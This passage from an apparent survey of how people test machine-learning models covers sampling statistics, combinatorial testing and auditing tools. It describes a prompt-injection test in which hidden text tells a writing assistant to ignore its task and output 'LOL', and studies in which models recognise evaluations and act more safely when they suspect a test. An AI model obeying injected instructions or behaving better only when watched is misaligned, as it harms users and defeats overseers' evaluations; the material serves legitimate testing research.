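This discovery might have come from having more images rather than more models. A feature that appears in 5% of images has a 34% chance of appearing at least once in eight images and an 81% chance in 32. The researchers could have tested this by showing some participants 32 images from the first model. Also, a pattern that someone sees across four models' images may not appear in the first model's images.

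Several participants said they began to look at overall patterns instead of individual images once all four sets appeared. This helps users spot stereotypes, but someone skimming 32 thumbnails could miss a single offensive image. Participants who spoke Portuguese or Chinese also found that English prompts produced more accurate images, a difference they would have missed by testing only in English.

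For larger numbers of images, a program can do the counting. *Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets the user choose how many images to generate and what to check, such as the doctor's gender. A language model labels every image, and the tool draws a bar chart of the results. The user can then compare the results for "doctor" with those for "nurse".

But the labels contain mistakes, and even a low error rate can badly distort a chart. One of the auditors whom Huang and colleagues interviewed beforehand said that automatic image labelling works only about 90% of the time. Suppose that 5 of 100 doctors are women and the labeller mislabels 10% of each gender. On average, it will label 4.5 of the women correctly and 9.5 of the men as women, so the chart will show about 14 women.

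Huang and colleagues tested Vipera and simpler versions of it with 20 students and four expert auditors. Many participants noticed that some labels were wrong, but only about half tried to correct them, and many trusted the wrong results. Correcting labels took time, and participants had just 15 minutes with each version. An auditor with a whole day might be more careful, but would probably also have many more images to check.

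### A grid of prompts for language models

Text takes longer to compare than images because a user can't take in 32 essays at a glance. *ChainForge* (Arawjo, Swoopes and colleagues, 2023) introduced a free workbench that sends many prompts to several language models and arranges the answers in a grid. The user builds a test by connecting boxes on the screen.

Their example concerns a writing assistant that can expand, shorten or rewrite a piece of text. Its developer worries about prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the text and the model obeys it. Here the hidden instruction is to ignore the task and output only "LOL". The developer writes a template with two blanks, one for the command and one for the text, and fills them with three commands and four attacks:

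3 commands × 4 attacks = 12 prompts

12 prompts × 4 models × 3 answers to each prompt = 144 answers

A short piece of code checks whether each answer starts with "LOL", and a chart shows how often the attacks succeeded against each model. The test took 15 minutes to build. In a sense, the template allows a sweep again, because one part of the prompt changes while the rest stays fixed. But the user has to supply the values, so the grid contains only attacks the user thought of.

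The grid also runs each prompt only three times per model, which gives 36 answers for each model. If every attack works 5% of the time, at least one will succeed in 84% of such tests. But if only one of the 12 prompts is vulnerable, just three of the 36 answers could reveal it, and the chance falls to 14%. Running every prompt 59 times on all four models would produce 2,832 answers. That is practical only with an automatic check, and a simple check can make mistakes, such as counting an answer that began "Sure! LOL" as a failed attack.

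Arawjo and colleagues observed 21 people using ChainForge for 75 minutes each. Most had a background in computing, engineering or science, and two had never programmed. In the opening task, everyone saw the same answers from three models, which had rewritten blunt emails such as "Why didn't you reply to my last email????" Participants had to choose the best model by two criteria: the answer should contain only the email, and the email should sound very professional. They still differed widely in how they interpreted the criteria and which they put first, so people using a chart that counts passing answers may disagree about what the test should be.

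Participants then investigated their own questions with a researcher's help. About half of them, especially those with little experience, only explored informally, sending a few prompts, reading the answers, changing something and trying again. Programmers and people who had audited language models soon set up automatic scoring, although a few built a scoring system and then sent it only one prompt. Some of them might have gone further with more time. Arawjo and colleagues also interviewed eight people who already used ChainForge or its code for real work, and some of those had built extensive tests.

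A beginner may run only a handful of prompts, even with a tool that can run 144. After five good answers in a row, they may see no need for a grid of prompts, but a fault that occurs in 5% of answers has a 77% chance of not appearing in five runs.

### When the model recognises a test

Some current models can recognise tests and behave differently in them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 language models could tell records of tests from records of real use well above chance. Alt found that three robot-controlling models acted unsafely less often when their written reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. One of the three, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely 24% of the time when it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the time otherwise.

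The suspicion may not have caused the whole difference. It appeared more often when a model gave a single answer than when it controlled a robot step by step, and models were safer in the single-answer settings anyway. In one run, the model noted in its reasoning that the environment was a simulated test but still mixed the dangerous chemicals.

A good answer to an obvious test question is weak evidence of how a model treats other users. For example, an employer checking a model for bias against women could paste in two real job applications that differ only in the name, with the request a busy manager would write. This looks much more like ordinary work than asking "Would you reject a candidate because she is a woman?", which is plainly a test. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), prompts in the style of an AI researcher made models 13% to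 27% more likely to indicate that they were in a test, even when their instructions said otherwise.

A language model's answer will rarely show that the model has recognised a prompt as a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six models differed between test questions and ordinary prompts. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had recognised a test.

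Realistic prompts seem to make models less likely to show signs of recognising a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that models showed these signs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In tests that simulated real use, the rate was within 2.6 times that of real use.

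## How much a set of chosen inputs can establish

A text box accepts too many prompts to count. Even on a form with a dozen menus, someone who tries every option in each menu has tested almost none of the possible combinations, though they may well feel that they have tested the model thoroughly.

### Twelve features with ten values each

Suppose a lender's model uses twelve features, each with ten possible values. That allows 10^12, or a trillion, different applicants. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 31,000 years.

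A user starts with one applicant and changes one feature at a time, putting each back before moving on to the next. Every feature has nine other values, so the user can reach:

1 + 12 × 9 = 109 applicants

None of these differs from the starting applicant in two features. There are 66 ways to pick two features out of twelve, and 9 × 9 = 81 ways to change both, so the user has missed:

66 × 81 = 5,346 applicants who differ in exactly two features

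Another 160,380 differ in exactly three.

The gap matters when features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose Dana's bank replaces its formula with a model that gives the same scores, except that it subtracts 1.5 from S for anyone over 60 with less than two years in the job.

| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Dana, aged 29, two years in the job | 0.56 |
| Age changed to 63 | 0.64 |
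| Years in the job changed to 1 | 0.54 |
| Both changed | 0.27 |

For Dana, sweeps of age and of job tenure would look exactly as they did before. From those sweeps, a user would expect a score of about 0.62 with both changes, enough for a loan. A sweep of job tenure for a 63-year-old would show the drop. An averaged sweep might not, because if one applicant in ten is over 60, the interaction lowers the average by only about 0.03.

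Software testers use covering arrays to include every pair of values in fewer tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Lei and Kacker, 2008) describes these as sets of tests arranged so that every combination of values for any two inputs appears at least once. (Larger arrays do the same for three or more inputs.) Few tests are needed because a single test with twelve features contains 66 pairs of values. For 20 inputs with ten values each, 180 tests are enough to include every pair, so 180 are also enough for twelve such inputs. The 109 applicants in the example contain only 1,254 of the 6,600 possible pairs, or 19%.

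Testing chosen inputs catches many faults in ordinary software, because one or two conditions are enough to trigger most of them. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system. A single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, and one or two values were enough for 93%. None of the failures they reviewed, in this system or others, needed more than six conditions. They also mention the USS Yorktown, a warship whose whole network crashed because of a zero in one database field.

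Testing all pairs of inputs can still miss faults. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker tested a 12-input part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 41 versions in which other researchers had planted realistic faults. Testing all pairs caught 53% of the faults, and testing all combinations of up to five inputs caught all of them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes testing all combinations of four to six inputs as "effectively exhaustive", but adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

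This may not carry over well to trained models. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that the method assumes most failures involve only a few inputs. In a trained model, all the features may jointly affect the score, so a test can include the bad pair without revealing the fault. For example, if the 63-year-old with one year in the job earned $80,000 instead of $42,000, the bank's new model would give a score of 0.62 and approve the loan, and a user who looked only at the decision would see nothing wrong.

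The user also needs to know the right answer for each input. Testers call this the oracle problem, and it is worse for a loan model than for a program that crashes. A covering array would produce 180 applicants with artificial combinations of features, and nobody knows which of them would repay.

Knowing the model's form makes the large number of possible inputs less of an obstacle. If the bank confirms that S is a plain weighted sum, five probes are enough to work out the original loan formula: one starting applicant, then one change to each of the four features. The user converts each score back with S = ln(score / (1 − score)) and calculates the weights, apart from small rounding errors. Thirteen probes would do the same for twelve features. Without the bank's confirmation, the user couldn't rule out an interaction, because the bank's new model could give the same five scores.

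### Thirty random cases without a failure

A regulator can learn about a model's failure rate without trying every combination of inputs. Suppose the regulator draws 30 applicants at random from the 50,000 who apply to the bank in a year, checks the model's answer for each, and finds no failures. If the model fails on a share p of all applicants, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. That chance is 21% if the failure rate is 5%, so finding no failures would not be surprising, but it is only about 0.1% if the failure rate is 20%.

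By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate for which the chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The regulator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about 9.5% of applicants. For this bank, that could still be 4,750 people a year. "95% confidence" means that someone who always used this method would set the limit too low at most 5% of the time.

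When p is small, the limit is about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which is about 0.05 when pn is 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications.

| Random cases, no failures | Exact limit | Rule of three |
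|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

The limit doesn't depend on whether the model has four features or twelve, because it concerns the people who actually apply, not the trillion possible applicants. For the same reason, it is little help in judging how the model treats small groups. In the bank's test data, 25 of 1,000 borrowers were over 60 with less than two years in the job. Even if the model failed on every such person, a random sample of 30 applicants would have a 47% chance of including none of them.

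The limit is also a poor estimate of a model's actual error rate. Suppose model A makes no errors on 30 random cases and model B makes five on 100. A manager who compares A's limit of 9.5% with B's observed rate of 5% would choose B, even though A made no errors. B's limit is about 10%, slightly higher than A's. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule of three to compare options can lead to this kind of incoherence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects more broadly that a figure chosen to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. It recommends combining the test results with existing knowledge, which here might be the failure rates of similar models at other banks.

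### Thirty cases that somebody picked

The calculation works only if each case is as likely to be a failure as an applicant drawn at random. People who pick their own cases have no reason to expect this.

Suppose the model is wrong about everyone with less than a year in their current job, and they make up 20% of applicants. A random sample of 30 would include at least one of them 99.9% of the time. But a loan officer might invent 30 applicants who resemble the bank's regular customers, all with at least a year in their jobs, and the model would get all 30 right. If the officer then reported a failure rate of at most 9.5%, the true rate would be more than twice that. Testing another 3,000 applicants of the same kind wouldn't reveal the error. Thirty variations on Dana have a similar weakness, since a model that is right about her will probably be right about most people who are nearly identical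 to her.

Thirty chosen cases look the same on the screen as thirty random ones, which is probably one reason users overestimate how much of the model's behavior they have tested. They remember seeing thirty correct answers, which seem like a large number.

People who choose their inputs can still find faults much faster than a random search would. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong. They tested two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, meant to help companies keep their advertisements off such pages. Workers entered a page's address and immediately saw the classifier's answer, much as in a what-if tool. They earned up to 50 cents for each confirmed mistake, with higher payments when the classifier had been confident.

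| Classifier | Errors among pages that workers chose | Errors in the comparison sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | 25% | 16% |

The comparison was fairly tough because the researchers had drawn the sample evenly across the classifier's range of confidence, which turns up more errors than random sampling. The errors in that sample were mostly near misses. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had classified as harmless with 100% confidence.

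Random search does badly here because the worst mistakes are rare. In an example from the paper, 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and the classifier misses 5% of those, so one page in 20,000 is a missed case. Among those 20,000 pages, someone checking at random would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. A person who suspects that the developers never thought about hatred of dwarves, a real case mentioned in the paper, can search for it directly.

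The 27% isn't an estimate of how often the classifier fails on the web, because it also reflects how good the workers were at finding mistakes. Choosing inputs can hide a fault, but it can just as easily exaggerate one, as in the claim that no liver patient under 45 could score high enough. The results also depended on which mistakes were easy to find. In an early version of the task, the workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged. The researchers cared about the hate speech it had missed, and had to set up a separate task for that.

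### Applicants who could not exist

An edit can easily create a person who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the job, and the model will still return a score. If the training data include nobody similar, the model produces that score by extrapolating a pattern beyond the data it was learned from.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) argues that several popular methods are misleading because they test models on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Permuting a feature means shuffling its values among the people in the data and measuring how much worse the predictions get. If a model uses both gender and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests it on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch object to sweeps for the same reason, as Apley did before them.

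A random forest produces such a score by averaging the results of many decision trees. Each tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions to match the applicant to a group of past customers, then returns the share of that group who repaid. Suppose repayment depends only on job tenure, and 60% of customers with a short tenure repaid, compared with 90% of those with a long one. Nearly all the customers with a short tenure were young, and nearly all those with a long tenure were older. A tree that uses age will then fit the data almost as well as one that uses tenure. Suppose the forest has equal numbers of each.

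A 55-year-old with 30 years in the job gets 0.90 from both the tenure trees and the age trees. If a user changes the age to 22 and leaves tenure at 30 years, the tenure trees still give 0.90 but the age trees give 0.60, and the forest's score falls to 0.75. The user has correctly observed what the model does with this input. But the two kinds of tree agree for nearly all real applicants, who get the score that tenure alone would have given them, so the user may be misled into concluding that the model penalises young people.

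Hooker and Mentch found this pattern in simulated data with two closely correlated features, only one of which affected the outcome. The forests' predictions were sensible where there were data, but in the empty regions they also changed with the irrelevant feature. The researchers also trained 100 neural networks on data of this kind. Away from the data, predictions varied much more from one network to the next, so a single network's prediction for an impossible person depends partly on chance in training.

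In a larger simulation with ten features, permutation made two correlated features seem more important than three others that mattered exactly as much. This happened with forests and neural networks but not linear models. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated the test and also got wrong values for the correlated features from unrestricted shuffling. Hooker and Mentch suspect that counterfactual methods may have a similar problem, though they didn't test this.

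One remedy is to mark the part of a sweep that is realistic for the person in question, as Hooker and Mentch do with solid lines in their plots. They knew which values were realistic because they had written the simulation, but a bank would have to estimate those values from its records.

Testing a model only on realistic inputs also causes problems. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) agree that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs may be irrelevant in practice, but show that existing methods for avoiding such inputs depend too much on how the data are distributed and can mislead people. For example, if a user compared only real 25-year-olds with real 55-year-olds, a model that ignored age but rewarded time in a job would seem to favour older people, because they tend to have been in their jobs longer.

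Another practical reply to Hooker and Mentch is that some impossible people do turn up in real records. In February 2004, a clinician in England mistakenly recorded an 11-year-old boy, Alexander Reid, as 145 cm tall and weighing 145 kg. That gave him a body mass index of 68.97, up from 14.88 two years earlier. Sixteen years later, a system that searched medical records for people vulnerable to Covid-19 selected him because of that figure. As a result, he was offered a vaccine before officials advised against giving the AstraZeneca vaccine to people under 30. According to the coroner's report, he would not otherwise have died when he did.

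In its reply to the coroner, the Royal College of General Practitioners (2024) listed several signs that a computer could have caught, including the repeated number and a weight more than twice that of even a very heavy boy of that age. But it doubted that software should refuse a body mass index of 68.97 outright, since some adults may have one.

Such errors are a small share of records but still numerous. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data* found that 99.91% of body mass index values in one American health system were plausible, which would leave 900 implausible values per million. *Quality of Hospital Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data* found 196 probable errors in height or weight, some of which looked as if someone had swapped the two. Both studies set the upper limit for a plausible body mass index at 70, so Alexander Reid's would have passed. The same limit would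 have caught the error reported in *Man offered vaccine after NHS error lists him as 6.2cm tall* (Hancock, 2021), which gave the man an index of 28,000.

Whether to try impossible inputs depends on the question. Users should avoid them when testing whether a model treats young people fairly. But a user who wants to know what happens to a patient whose height and weight were recorded incorrectly has to enter the incorrect values, and a tool that greys out impossible values would prevent this.

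### Testing what one already believes

People also tend to choose inputs that suit the idea they already have. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he would say whether each one fitted. They were to announce the rule once they felt highly confident of it.

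The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student guessed "increasing by two", tried sets such as 8, 10, 12, and learned each time that the set fitted the actual rule. Only six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. They had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for the students who announced a wrong rule. Even after Wason told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried fitted that same rule in 16 of 31 cases.

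The same thing can happen with the original loan formula. Suppose a user suspects that the model rejects people because they are young, and enters applicants aged 22, 25 and 28, each with an income of $30,000, $12,000 of debt and one year in the job. The model rejects all three, with scores below 0.50, so the suspicion seems right. But it also rejects a 55-year-old with the same finances, who scores 0.56. The user would have discovered this only by testing someone they expected the model to accept.

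Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, describe what Wason's students did as a positive test strategy, which means trying cases that one expects to have the property of interest. The strategy fails in Wason's task because every set that fits the guess "increasing by two" also fits the true rule, so no such set can prove the guess wrong. They argue that in many other situations, a positive test is the best way to find out that one is mistaken.

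Suppose the model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applicants, and a user believes these are the 50 applicants under 25. In fact, only 20 of the errors involve applicants under 25.

- If the user tests someone under 25, the chance of refuting the idea is 30/50, or 60%, because the model is right about 30 of them.
- If the user tests someone older, the chance is 30/950, or about 3%, because the other 30 errors are spread among 950 people.

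The positive test is 19 times as likely to reveal the mistake. Klayman and Ha show that the positive test is the more likely to do so whenever fewer than half of cases have the property and the guess covers about the right number of cases. They think most real questions meet these conditions, since people usually investigate uncommon things such as diseases.

Their defence doesn't help a user who believes the model works. The property this user has in mind, a correct answer, is common, so the advantage is reversed. If they believe the model is right about everyone aged 25 or over, testing an applicant of that age has only a 3% chance of revealing an error. After 20 such applicants, they would still have a 53% chance of having seen no error.

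This suggests asking people where the model fails instead of whether it works. Workers in the *Beat the Machine* experiment had that task, so the cases they expected to fail were the ones worth trying. A variation on Wason's experiment, which Klayman and Ha describe, also gives this idea some support. The experimenters called each set of numbers either "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fit the rule. People then treated DAX and MED as two rules to work out, tested each by looking for examples of it, and did much better. Similarly, a loan officer could try to describe the people the model gets wrong as a group of their own, even before finding any.

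### What one probe can settle

All of this assumes good faith, because testing inputs cannot rule out behaviour that someone has hidden in a model on purpose.

Testing can still settle some questions, because a single failure refutes any claim that a model never fails. If the bank says that a higher income never lowers anyone's score, one applicant whose score drops after a raise proves it wrong, even if the claim holds for the other trillion. It doesn't matter how the user found that applicant, but the user must be sure that the result is a failure. A drop in score is easy to see, while a wrong prediction about repayment may never be discovered. If the claim is about real customers, the applicant must also be someone who could exist.

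Successful tests can't prove that a model always behaves a certain way unless they cover every possible input. A program could do this for a very small model, since four features with ten values each give only 10,000 combinations, but it is infeasible with twelve such features or a text box. A single failure also doesn't show how common failures are. Estimating that requires a random sample of inputs and, for models whose answers vary, repeated runs.

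A person asking about their own case doesn't need a sample. Under the original formula, Dana's score of 0.61 with $14,000 of debt has no margin of error, and it holds as long as the bank keeps the same model and her other details don't change. If paying off the debt takes her a year, she will be 30 and have three years in the job, but she can enter those values too, and her score will be 0.63.

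## Tools that direct users to untested inputs

People who choose their own inputs often pick ordinary ones, and most what-if tools don't direct them to others. Since 2011, researchers have built tools that suggest what to check next, show how much training data resembles an input, or turn one idea into a test on many examples. In two experiments, people found more errors with this kind of help. Some tools also show how much a user has covered, although those figures can be misleading.

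### Ranking answers by how likely they are to be wrong

*Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) describes WYSIWYT/ML, short for "what you see is what you test" applied to machine learning. The tool is designed for people who may be the only ones able to tell whether a model's answers are correct, such as someone whose email program has learned from their habits how to file messages into folders. It lists the model's answers and puts a green square next to each one, with stronger colour for those most worth checking. The user marks an answer with a tick or a cross.

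Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, compared three ways of deciding which answers come first:

- Confidence ranking starts with the messages for which the model gives its own answer the lowest probability.
- Distance ranking starts with the messages whose words are least like those in the training data.
- Keyword ranking starts with the messages that contain the fewest of the 20 most informative words.

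Groce and colleagues first tested the rankings without users, on texts whose correct topics they knew. One model misclassified only 3.5% of all the texts, but 63% of those that confidence ranking selected. They also simulated what users might do on their own, such as checking a typical example of each topic. This usually did no better than choosing at random and sometimes did worse, because even a poor model gets typical examples right.

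Confidence ranking almost inevitably misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. Distance ranking found significantly more of these errors than random selection did in three of the six combinations of model and dataset.

The researchers then recruited 48 people, none of them computer science majors. Each person spent ten minutes with each of four versions of the tool, checking 200 online messages about cars, motorcycles, computers or religion. The model had put 30 of them under the wrong topic.

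| Version | Errors found, out of 30 | Helpfulness, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence ranking | 12.2 | 5.3 |
| Distance ranking | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| Keyword ranking | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| No guidance | 6.5 | 2.9 |

The study gives strong evidence that guidance helps, because everyone tried every version and the researchers knew the right answers. Even with the best version, though, people missed about 18 of the 30 errors.

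The errors people missed depended partly on the ranking. One message asked whether anyone knew about the Mission Aviation Fellowship, and the model classified it with high confidence as being about computers instead of religion. Confidence ranking therefore gave it a low priority, and only 9 of 24 people found the error. Keyword ranking gave it the highest priority because it contained none of the 20 informative words, and 19 of 23 people found the error. Kulesza and colleagues suggest combining the rankings.

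The share of errors near the top of a ranked list doesn't show how often the model fails overall, so a user who judged the model by it might reject a very good one. The same is true of the share of errors among the web pages that workers picked in *Beat the Machine*.

### Extending one verdict to similar messages

When a user marks a message, WYSIWYT/ML gives the same verdict to unmarked messages that are similar enough and have the same predicted topic. These extra ticks and crosses appear in grey. The tool measures similarity by the words that two messages share. In the simplest form of this measure, which records only whether a word occurs:

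similarity = shared words / √(different words in message 1 × different words in message 2)

The prototype extended a verdict whenever the similarity was above 0.05. Under the simple formula, two messages with 25 distinct words each would need to share only two words, since 2/25 = 0.08. The prototype may have weighted words differently, but 0.05 is a low threshold on a scale that runs up to 1.

A bar at the bottom of the screen shows coverage, the share of messages that the user or the tool has judged. Groce and colleagues give an example with ten messages. Nine are similar and have the same predicted topic, while the tenth is unlike them and has a different predicted topic. Checking one of the nine brings coverage to 90%, but checking only the tenth brings it to 10%. The fastest way to fill the bar is therefore to start with a typical message, although the odd one may well be more likely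 to be misclassified.

In the study, people tested about 55 messages per session, and the tool's verdicts raised the total to 117 out of 200. Two people reached 100%. The grey marks were less informative than they looked:

- The tool added about 55 ticks per session, and 92% of them were right. But the model was right about 85% of the messages to begin with, so a tick on every message would have been right 85% of the time.
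- It added about seven crosses per session, and only 19% of them were right. Since 15% of all the messages were errors, a grey cross was little better than a random guess.

At 92% accuracy, about four of the 55 grey ticks in each session were on wrong answers, so skipping the ticks when looking for errors was less safe than Groce and colleagues write. Average coverage was 59%, and people using the guided versions found only 33% to 41% of the errors. Even a user with 100% coverage could have missed several errors.

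The bar would mislead less if it showed the user's own verdicts separately from the tool's. Users could also check a random sample of grey ticks. If 8% of the ticks are wrong, a sample of 20 has an 81% chance of including at least one mistake.

One advantage of the bar over a simple count of tests is that coverage falls when messages arrive that are unlike any the user has checked, or when the model changes its answers as it learns. A drop is a sign that earlier tests may no longer be enough, though the study didn't examine whether people act on it.

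### Showing the training examples that resemble an input

A user can also ask how much relevant data the model had to learn from. Harini Suresh, a computer scientist then at MIT, worked on a tool that helps answer this for one input at a time. *Context and Participation in Machine Learning* (Suresh, 2023) presents it alongside Kaleidoscope, a tool for testing groups of examples. Both are for people who have to decide whether to rely on a model that someone else built.

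*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a tool for a model that classifies heartbeats as normal or as one of three irregular types. The model classified 98.3% of all beats correctly, but only about 70% of beats of the two rarest types. For each beat, the tool finds the 50 training examples closest to it in the model's internal representation. It shows how many belong to each type and overlays their curves. Curves that closely match the input suggest that the training data included many similar beats. If the curves vary widely or look unlike the input, the model may have had too few similar examples or learned the wrong features.

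The user can also stretch, compress, amplify or dampen any part of the beat and see which training examples are now closest. In the loan example, the applicant with an income of $900,000 would appear next to 50 past borrowers who all earned $150,000 or less. The user would have to look at those incomes to notice the problem, because the tool always finds 50 neighbours and ranks them without showing how close they are. Its designers left out the distances because they would have meant little to a doctor.

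Eleven physicians and three medical students tried three displays, with 12 beats in each. The model was wrong about four of the 12.

| Display | Agreed with right predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and highlighted parts of the beat | 64% | 73% |
| Similar training examples | 70% | 48% |
| Similar training examples and editor | 67% | 50% |

Seeing similar examples seems to have reduced over-reliance, while adding the editor made no further difference. The comparison is rough because the study was small and participants always used the editor last. Those who didn't agree with a wrong prediction hadn't necessarily found the right answer. Many of these doctors reasonably wanted more information about the patient first.

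The main weakness was that participants saw poor matches but didn't realise that the training data might contain too few beats of that type. They understood once the researchers explained this after the session. A short note on how rare each type was in the training data might have helped.

Some participants, especially the students, couldn't think of anything to test with the editor. Others used it to confirm what they already believed. One physician thought a beat was ventricular, one of the irregular types, partly because it was narrow. The physician predicted that the model would call the beat normal if it were stretched, and became more confident in the diagnosis when it did. Another physician in the study gave the standard view, that ventricular beats should have a broad main spike. The edit correctly showed how the model responded to width, but it may have strengthened the first physician's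 mistaken idea about ventricular beats.

### From one idea to a test on 187 comments

Kaleidoscope lets a user test a model on a whole group of real examples. Suresh, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) tried it on models that flag comments for removal from online forums. Reddit, for instance, has many forums with different rules, so a model that suits one may be useless in another.

Suppose a user of Reddit's news forum thinks the model should flag insults against moderators. The tool has 15,000 comments from the forum, including 5,000 that moderators removed. The test takes four steps:

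1. The user searches for "mods". The tool sorts the results into three groups: long discussions, anti-Islamic insults and short hostile remarks. The user keeps the two groups of insults.
2. The tool looks for comments with similar meanings. A language model has already turned every comment into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. The tool averages the lists of the chosen comments and finds other comments close to that average. Some of these complain about censorship without using the word "mods".
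3. The user adds the comments that fit and searches again. After four or five rounds, the results become repetitive, and the set contains 187 comments.
4. The user specifies that the model should flag all of them and runs the test. It flags 34.2%, or 64 of the 187.

The user can then read the 123 comments that the model missed, and can run the same test on another model.

Kaleidoscope can also make the same edit to every comment in a set. One participant in the user study added "Yes, I'm gay" to a set of harmless comments, and the average probability of removal rose by 26.2% with one model and 52.4% with another. An average over many comments is much stronger evidence of a fault than one odd result.

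Comparing two sets of inputs can reveal differences that editing one set does not. Another participant found that a model was 25.3% less likely to flag transphobic comments than homophobic ones, but replacing "gay" with "trans" in the homophobic comments made no significant difference. The two sets differed in other ways, so someone who tried only the edit would have concluded that the model treated both kinds of abuse alike.

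### What the Reddit users concluded

Ten Reddit users and three moderators tried Kaleidoscope in sessions of about an hour. A set of comments took between 3 and 12 minutes to build and contained 122 comments on average. Participants often discovered useful search terms while building sets, such as the disguised spelling "p1rate bay". One participant found that a model flagged 98% of personal attacks but only 8% of comments about piracy. The participant doubted the model would suit a film forum but thought it might work in another forum, where insults were the main problem.

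The evidence supports that conclusion well, but it supports others less well. Participants mostly tested whether the model flagged comments that broke a rule, and a model that flagged everything would pass all such tests. One moderator was pleased that the model caught nearly two thirds of the comments that accused other users of making up their stories, and said it was "outperforming all the moderators out there". The test didn't show how many acceptable comments the model would also remove. To learn that, the moderator would have needed a second set of harmless comments.

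Kaleidoscope doesn't display a coverage figure, so users decide when a set is complete, usually when the search returns only repeats or irrelevant comments. Repeats suggest that few similar comments are left, but the search may have missed comments that express the same idea in very different words. Participants partly dealt with this by searching again with a new term. They still couldn't test things that were rare in the data. One tried to collect positive discussions of LGBT topics from a humour forum, but the search kept returning negative comments.

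How someone builds a test set can also change the result. Suresh and colleagues used three tools to test whether a model would flag political comments, which break the humour forum's rules. With CheckList, which fills in sentence templates, they generated sets of 30,600 and 8,800 sentences. The model missed 99% of one set and 86% of the other. It missed 80% of the 124 comments they found by searching for politicians' names in Errudite, and 66% of the 272 comments they collected with Kaleidoscope.

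The 30,600 sentences were all variations on one pattern, but a small-sample warning would never flag them. The 272 real comments are probably a better guide to how the model would perform in the forum, although they aren't a random sample either.

### Letting a language model suggest the tests

Kaleidoscope's users still have to come up with an idea to test. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a language model suggests ways to test a shopping chatbot. The user describes a shopper, a product and a type of failure to look for, and the tool suggests three messages to send. One suggested message is a question about which supplements a mother could take instead of medication she can't afford. The user can send a suggestion, edit it or write something else. Another program then looks for failures in the chatbot's reply, and a third drafts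 a report.

The researchers tested the tool with 71 students, most of whom had never done this kind of testing. Each student spent 12 minutes with the AI help and 12 minutes without it.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 248 | 310 |
| Messages that produced a failure | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Different strategies tried per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |

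The help clearly led students to find more failures, but 35 of the 71 found none with or without it. The suggestions didn't lead the group to any new kinds of test, since even without help the students had together tried every strategy on the researchers' list at least once. But only two students had tried asking for private information, so a chart that marked each strategy as covered after one attempt would have shown complete coverage on very little evidence. The tool's developer dashboard avoids this by showing the number of attempts, including unsuccessful ones.

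Suggestions can also narrow what people try. Nearly half the students sent only messages that the language model had written, and six described how its suggestions limited their own ideas. Google's Gemini 2.5 models powered both the suggestions and the chatbot, so the two may have shared blind spots. Huang and colleagues heard similar concerns about the suggestions in Vipera, their tool for testing image generators. Five participants thought the suggestions might become repetitive or stop making sense. An expert said that if he had started with a version that offered guidance, he would probably have relied on it and missed what he learned from looking at the images.

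In Park and colleagues' study, the program that looked for failures reported far too many. It reported a failure after 275 of the 310 messages, while the researchers counted only 51 successes. Some of the other reports may have been about real problems that the student wasn't looking for, but several students complained that the program flagged harmless replies. Even so, the students chose the same failure category as the program in 264 of the 275 cases, and they submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged.

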